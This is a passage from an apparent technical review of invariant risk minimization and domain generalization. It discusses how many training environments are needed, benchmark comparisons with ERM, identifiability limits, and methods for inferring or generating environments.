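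This small drop averages opposite effects. With λ = 100, a misleading name reduced accuracy on negative reviews by 14.8 points and increased it on positive reviews by 5.1. IRM had therefore overcorrected on positive reviews while remaining sensitive to the shortcut on negative ones. At λ = 75, the effect on positive reviews was almost zero, but accuracy on negative reviews still fell by 12.4 points. A single penalty weight did not remove both associations, possibly because the frozen language model had already learned different things about the two actors.

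These environments come from deliberate resampling or editing. Natural divisions in the data may not reveal the relevant shortcut. According to Grunenwald and colleagues, Dranker, He and Belinkov found in 2021 that IRM helped little when they used the genres of a text-inference dataset as environments. It helped more when they built environments to differ in a known bias.

### Benchmarks where ERM matches IRM

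The best-known negative evidence comes from DomainBed, a set of seven image tasks that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used to compare nine methods. They trained 45,900 networks and gave every method the same tuning effort. When they tuned on the training environments, ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy and IRM 66.0%. Most of that difference comes from one task, DomainNet. Without it, the averages are 71.3% and 71.1%. No method beat ERM by more than one point on average, whichever way they tuned.

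A tie between IRM and ERM is hard to interpret without knowing what changes between the environments. In one task, the environments are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that, outside Colored MNIST, the environments change how images look but probably not which label belongs to an image. This resembles covariate shift, for which Ahuja and colleagues showed that ERM and IRM can have the same ideal solution. IRM might then have no advantage over ERM, even with ideal coverage of the possible environments.

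Colored MNIST is the exception. When tuned on the test environment, IRM led by so much there that it came out ahead in the overall average, 69.2% to 68.9%. On the other six tasks, ERM averaged 70.7% and IRM 69.0%.

Later work has questioned whether such benchmarks reward ignoring environmental features. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, start from the common finding that models that are more accurate on data like the training set also tend to be more accurate on the shifted test data. If a benchmark penalized reliance on environmental features, some models should gain accuracy on the training-like data at the expense of accuracy on the shifted data. They derived conditions under which a shift reveals such reliance and audited leading datasets. In most, the two accuracies still rose together, which suggests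 that the shifts don't make the environmental features harmful.

Averages can also hide harmful shifts. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that widely used benchmarks contain groups of similar test examples on which the positive relation breaks down. ERM can therefore score well overall and still fail seriously on part of the test data.

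The narrow range of shifts in the datasets and the use of pretrained networks also limit these comparisons. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes many of the gains reported before DomainBed to inconsistent evaluation, and notes that work on a later benchmark, NICO++, found only a narrow range of shifts in earlier datasets. Most DomainBed tasks also start from pretrained networks. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2025) questions how much of the recent progress comes from the training methods rather than stronger pretraining. If a network has already learned to recognize sketches in pretraining, testing it on sketches shows little about what it learned from the training environments.

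### Why the covering claim remains untested

The non-linear argument of Rosenfeld and colleagues depends on many environmental features taking unfamiliar values. In Colored MNIST, colour has only two values, and both occur in every environment. Changing how often colour matches the label therefore creates no new region where a network could switch from ignoring colour to using it. The planted words have the same limitation, and Grunenwald and colleagues trained only a linear classifier. So when two environments suffice in these experiments, the covering argument does not apply.

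The threshold tests by Rosenfeld, Aubin and their colleagues used linear predictors and, by default, only five or six environmental features. They support a threshold close to d_e + 1 environments, but they are too small and simple to show whether flexible networks need exponentially more.

DomainBed's photographs may contain many environmental features, and its networks are flexible, but each task has only three to six environments, and nobody knows how many directions the shifts involve. A poor result for IRM on DomainBed could come from lack of coverage, pretraining, tuning or a test that doesn't penalize shortcuts.

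A more direct experiment would train flexible networks on data in which the experimenter sets the number of independently varying environmental features. It would increase that number from a few to hundreds, keep the strength of the bias fixed, and measure how many environments IRM needs. If the number of environments needed rose steeply, that would show that the construction's weakness also affects trained networks. If it rose slowly, that would suggest that training avoids the construction's predictors, but would not disprove that they exist.

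## Why the required number is hard to know in advance

Nobody can compute the linear threshold of d_e + 1 environments from the training data alone, because d_e counts the features whose relation to the label can change, and separating those from the invariant features is the problem IRM is meant to solve. Matymov, Tran and Filippone (2025) describe the same circularity in *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery*, where identifying spurious correlations requires suitable environments, which are hard to choose without already knowing which correlations are spurious.

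The number also depends on where people will use the model, because that determines which kinds of variation the training environments must cover. If people will use a cow classifier only in countries that differ only in how often cows stand on grass, two environments with different rates may be enough. If they will also use it in snow and with night-time cameras, it needs more environments, even if the training photographs stay the same.

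### Two worlds with the same training data

A small example turns this difficulty into a proof. Suppose the classes are equally common, and three features each have variance 1 given the label. There are two training environments, with these means:

| Feature | Mean in environment 1 | Mean in environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| z | y | y |
| u | 2y | 2y |
| v | 3y | y |

In both worlds, z is invariant and v is environmental. The worlds differ only in u, which is invariant in world A, like the animal's shape, and environmental in world B, like a background cue. In world B, the mean of u happened to be the same in both training environments, but it may be −2y in a later one.

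World A has one environmental feature, so two environments are enough. World B has two, so it needs a third environment in which u changes. The optimal invariant predictor in world A uses the score 2z + 4u and is right 98.7% of the time, while the one in world B uses z alone and is right 84% of the time. If 2z + 4u is used in world B, its accuracy falls to 9% when u reverses.

Both worlds produce the same training distributions. An algorithm therefore returns the same predictor in both, or the same distribution over predictors if it is randomized, so it can't be reliably right in both. Neither can a statistical test of whether the environments are sufficient, since its result depends only on the data. Adding more examples, or more environments in which u keeps its mean of 2y, does not help.

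IRM returns 2z + 4u in both worlds, which is correct in A but dangerous in B. A rule that always ignored u would be safe in B but would lose almost 15 percentage points of accuracy in A.

*From Approximation to Emergence* uses the same reasoning to show why a lack of support overlap is a problem. Two tasks can match on all the training data and still have opposite labels in regions with no training inputs. In worlds A and B, by contrast, every value of u may appear in training, and only its relation to the label is uncertain.

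### What further evidence can settle

Data from a new environment can refute an apparent invariance. If u has mean y in a third environment, the best coefficient on u falls from 4 to 2, which rules out world A. If u keeps its old mean, both worlds remain possible. Such evidence can therefore raise a researcher's estimate of d_e but can't put an upper limit on it.

Counting the directions in which class means move gives such a lower estimate. Ten environments can reveal at most nine directions. If each new environment adds another, there are probably more to find. If the count stops at four, the collection method probably varies only four things, and future environments may still differ in other ways.

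A zero penalty in IRMv1 doesn't guarantee success either. The score 2z + 4u has zero penalty in both training environments, whichever world they come from.

Researchers often hold out one environment, train on the rest and measure accuracy on the one held out. This exposes reliance on v if v's mean differs in that environment, but it tests only for the kinds of variation present in the environments already collected. Suppose they have five environments and u has mean 2y in all of them. Whichever one they hold out, 2z + 4u scores 98.7% and the predictor based on z alone scores 84%. In world B, the wrong predictor would score higher all five times.

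### Diversity measured on learned features

Zhou and colleagues propose a way to estimate diversity from a trained network's features. For each feature, they calculate the correlation with the label in every environment and subtract the lowest from the highest. The median of these ranges is the estimate. They suggest estimating diversity before blaming poor results on the algorithm or the optimizer.

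In the two-worlds example, the ranges are 0 for z, 0 for u and 0.24 for v, so the median is 0 even though the environments are sufficient in world A. If the network had three more features that behaved like v, the median would rise to 0.24, but u would still be untested. The statistic can show that many features have varied, but it can't distinguish a feature that never varies from one that hasn't varied yet.

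The smallest eigenvalue of the environment-difference matrix measures variation in the least varied direction, and it has the same problem. The matrix includes only environmental features. For the means above, it contains only v in world A, and its smallest eigenvalue is (3 − 1)² = 4. In world B it also contains u, and its smallest eigenvalue is 0. Including every feature would always give 0 if any of them were invariant, so calculating the useful value requires knowing which features to leave out.

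### Inferring environments from pooled data

Many datasets have no environment labels. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) proposes a method, EIIL, that creates them. EIIL takes a reference classifier, usually trained by ERM, and searches for the division of the examples into two groups that makes this classifier violate IRM's constraint the most. It then trains a new model on the two groups with IRM or another method that uses environments.

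Colored MNIST shows why this can work. ERM relies on colour there, so the most revealing division puts the examples whose colour matches the label in one group and the rest in the other. Colour is then always right in one group and never in the other, while the digit's shape is right 75% of the time in both. The contrast is much smaller in the original environments, where colour is right 80% and 90% of the time. EIIL reached 68.4% test accuracy, compared with 65.5% for IRM with the original environments and 13.8% for ERM. The difference between EIIL and IRM is about the size of the variation between runs, so EIIL roughly matched IRM even though it wasn't given the environment labels.

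The method assumes that its ERM reference classifier relies on the shortcut. Creager and colleagues tested this by changing the label noise. With 5% noise, shape is right 95% of the time and colour 85%, so an ERM reference relies on shape. The division then makes shape look unstable, while colour is right 85% of the time in both groups, so IRM would keep colour, the wrong feature. In their experiments, EIIL matched or beat IRM when more than 20% of the labels were noisy and failed when fewer than 10% were. A reference programmed to use colour worked at every noise level, but writing it required knowing that colour was the shortcut.

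The assumption can be reasonable. On the Waterbirds photographs, EIIL combined with DRO raised accuracy on the worst group from 60.3% to 78.7%, while DRO with the true group labels reached 84.6%. Partly trained reference models worked better there, and Creager and colleagues suspected this was because networks learn easy background cues early. They suggested choosing a reference in general by using validation data that show the kind of shift expected after training, but such data would be a new source of outside information.

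### Why pooled data are not enough

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, proved that no method can infer the right environments from inputs and labels alone. Their example has two binary features and two environments of equal size. The percentages show how often each feature agrees with the label:

| Process | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 invariant | 75% in both | 80% and 90% |
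| Feature 2 invariant | 80% and 70% | 85% in both |

Under either process, feature 1 agrees with the label 75% of the time in the pooled data, and feature 2 agrees 85% of the time. Because the two features err independently, both processes produce the same pooled distribution, so the data can't distinguish them without environment labels. IRM can identify the right feature in each case when it has those labels. This limit differs from the one in worlds A and B, where environment labels are present and still don't help.

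Lin and colleagues built image versions of both processes, with shape as feature 1 and colour as feature 2. EIIL scored 67.2% in the test when shape was invariant and 17.8% when colour was. IRM with environment labels scored 66.4% and 84.7%, respectively. They also proved more generally that, for any pooled distribution of this type, another process with different invariant features could have generated it.

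Their remedy, ZIN, uses an additional variable recorded with each example, such as the time or place. It learns how to divide the examples by this variable so that the invariance penalty is as large as possible, while the featurizer tries to keep the penalty small. When the featurizer selects whole features, ZIN identifies the invariant ones under two main conditions:

- Once the invariant features are known, no division based on the additional variable gives further information about the label.
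- For every environmental feature, some division based on that variable changes the feature's relation to the label.

Lin and colleagues proved that ZIN can fail if either condition is not met. The first condition rules out additional variables that directly cause the label or result from it. It also rules out a search that can assign each example to an environment freely, as EIIL's does, because that search could separate the positive examples from the negative ones. Checking this condition requires knowing how the additional variable and the label are causally connected. The second condition raises the same problem as worlds A and B, since a feature that never changes with time or place still passes for an invariant one.

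In their experiments, ZIN's accuracy depended on the choice of additional variables. In a land-cover task, they trained on satellite data from outside Africa and tested on Africa. ERM reached 58.3%, ZIN 66.1% with location as the additional variable, and ZIN 62.5% with climate. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower score with climate to climate containing information about land cover, which violates the first condition. In another task, models predicted whether people in CelebA portraits were smiling, and gender was the shortcut. With one additional annotation, such as whether the person looked young, ZIN's accuracy on the worst test environment was 47.6%, the same as ERM's. With seven annotations it reached 67.3%, while IRM with environments based on gender reached 75.0%.

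### Generating environments

Matymov and colleagues' method, UAED, instead learns the environments during training. A researcher specifies a family of transformations, such as rotations or different strengths of the link between colour and label, and UAED learns a probability distribution over this family together with the model. It can use IRM, REx or another robust objective, averaged over the learned distribution.

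Choosing the family of transformations requires outside knowledge. Anyone who lists the strength of the colour–label link as something to vary already suspects that colour is a shortcut. A shortcut that no transformation in the family changes goes undetected, as u does in world B.

The researcher must also choose a prior distribution over the transformations. Training minimizes the sum of the average risk, the invariance penalty and a term that grows as the learned distribution moves away from the prior. This last term keeps the environments varied. Without it, the method could put all its probability on one easy transformation, and REx's penalty would be zero because a single environment has no variance in risk.

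The accompanying guarantee covers only test distributions over transformations that are close to the learned one. For losses between 0 and 1, it adds √(ρ/2) to the bound on the average risk, where ρ limits how far the test distribution can be from the learned one, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the learned distribution gives a transformation probability p, a test set that uses only that transformation has divergence log(1/p). Once p is below about 13.5%, the added term exceeds 1, the largest possible loss, so the bound is uninformative. The guarantee therefore gives little protection in the single worst environment, which is the one IRM targets.

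Even one dataset without environment labels can be enough if the assumptions are strong. In *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026) assume that the label equals a causal function of the inputs plus noise that is independent of that function's value. The causal function then has the same mean squared error on examples where its value is low as on examples where it is high. Their method creates synthetic environments by reweighting the data according to the predicted value, and penalizes a predictor whose error changes across them.

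The three-variable regression shows the limit of this test. With σ² = 10, the causal rule Ŷ = X₁ has an error of 10 at every predicted value. But because all the variables are Gaussian, the ordinary regression on X₁ and X₂ also has a constant error, of only 0.91. A method that chose the most accurate predictor with a constant error would therefore choose this regression over the causal rule. Yang and colleagues also need an orthogonality condition to identify the causal function, and that condition must fail here. They acknowledge that one cannot test the causal interpretation of their noise assumption with data from one distribution.

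### Counting randomly drawn environments

A statistical approach doesn't require deciding which features are environmental. It assumes that training and future environments are independent random draws from the same population. If u has the same relation to the label in ten training environments, a researcher can be 95% confident that the relation differs in at most 26% of environments in the population. With 100 training environments, the limit is 3%.

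Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, developed this idea for choosing among a whole class of classifiers. "Domain" is their word for an environment. They fix an error limit τ and a margin α, and say that the class *shatters* a set of environments if, for every way of picking some of them, it contains a classifier with

- error below τ − α in every environment picked, and
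- error above τ in every other environment in the set.

The *domain shattering dimension* D is the size of the largest set of environments that the class can shatter. When D is large, classifiers can succeed and fail in many different combinations of environments, so success in some environments gives little information about the others.

In a simple case based on Colored MNIST, suppose the class contains only two rules, one that follows shape and one that follows colour, with τ = 0.3 and α = 0.04. In an environment where colour disagrees with the label 90% of the time, the shape rule's error is 0.25 and the colour rule's is 0.9, so the class shatters that environment. Shattering two environments would take four classifiers, so D is 1.

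Their learner is DRO with the error rate as the risk. Suppose that some classifier in the class keeps its error below τ by slightly more than α in every environment. With n random training environments, the learner's error then exceeds τ in at most a share of new environments of order

(D·log²n + log(1/δ))/n,

with probability at least 1 − δ. Dwork and colleagues also proved that no method can do much better in general. Their lower bound matches apart from the log²n factor, although it uses a slightly stricter error limit and may require adding a few environments to the population.

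Suppose that in Colored MNIST, colour is reversed in 10% of all environments and disagrees with the label 10% of the time in the rest. A random sample of 29 environments has a 95% chance of containing at least one reversed environment, and one is enough for the learner to reject the colour rule.

The dimension D is generally hard to compute, as Dwork and colleagues acknowledge, but it is at most of order V·log(1/α). Here V is the class's *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way. Linear classifiers with 1,000 inputs have a VC dimension of 1,001, so thousands of environments, up to constants and logarithms, are enough no matter which features vary. An unrestricted featurizer has no finite VC dimension, so the bound gives no number for it.

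This approach doesn't need d_e, but it does need random sampling. Dwork and colleagues had in mind medical research in which leading research hospitals supply the data and remote communities use the results. Hospitals that can afford to take part in research are not a random sample of all hospitals, so the bound doesn't apply there.

The guarantee of Dwork and colleagues also has a weaker aim than IRM. Many analyses of new environments consider only average error, but as Dwork and colleagues point out, an average error of 25% could mean no errors in three-quarters of environments and nothing but errors in the rest. Their guarantee is stronger because it limits the share of environments with a high error, but it still permits some failures, while IRM's worst-case risk allows none. If colour were reversed in one environment in a million, the learner would almost certainly never see such a case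 and could keep the colour rule and still meet their guarantee, even though it would fail IRM's worst-case standard.

The earlier example with 1,000 environmental features shows the same difference. The constructed predictor failed when the correlations reversed, but random draws from that population would almost never produce a reversal. Whether ten environments are enough in that example depends on whether the predictor must also work in environments that are extremely rare in the population.

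### Limiting the damage when the risk is uncertain

If the data can't determine which world is true, a researcher can still look for the predictor with the smallest worst-case error across the worlds compatible with the data. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, analyzed this approach for a linear regression in which environments add shifts to the inputs and a hidden cause may affect both the inputs and the label.

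With one input, the model is

X = A + η

Y = βX + ξ

where A is the environment's shift, η has variance 1, and the hidden cause may make η and ξ correlated. Suppose that A was zero throughout training and that the regression of Y on X has slope 1. The slope might be 1 because X causes Y, with β = 1. It might also be 1 because the hidden cause moves both, with β = 0. In the first case, shifting X also shifts Y, and the regression still works. In the second, shifting X leaves Y where it was, and the regression goes wrong.

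Training data can't determine β here, so the researcher must supply two limits. Say that β lies between −1 and 1 and that the average of A² in future environments is at most s. A predictor bX then has a worst-case risk of

s(1 + |b|)² + (1 − b)² + the error variance of the training regression.

The first term is the possible damage from an unfamiliar shift, and the second is the accuracy lost by departing from the training slope. The best b is (1 − s)/(1 + s) when s is below 1, and zero otherwise. With no shift, the best predictor is the ordinary regression. At s = 0.5, b falls to one-third, and from s = 1 onwards the best predictor ignores X. At s = 4, the first two terms add up to 5 for the predictor that ignores X and 16 for the ordinary regression.

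The general theorem follows the same pattern. The training environments determine the causal weights only in the directions in which they shifted the inputs. If future shifts stay in those directions, the worst-case risk is known, even when some causal weights are not. If future shifts include new directions, even the best achievable risk grows in proportion to the size of the new shifts. Once those shifts are large enough, the best predictor puts no weight on the new directions.

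This changes the question from how many environments are enough to how much harm the missing ones could do. The answer still depends on outside limits on the shifts and the causal weights, and on a linear model in which environments don't alter the noise in Y.

Kostin and colleagues also tried the method on gene-activity data from single cells, where each environment came from switching off one gene. They trained on untreated cells and cells with one gene switched off, then tested on data with a growing share of cells that had a different gene switched off. Methods that protect against the shifts seen in training did best when the test data contained no new shifts. As the share of new shifts grew, those methods fell further behind the predictor that allowed for shifts in unseen directions.
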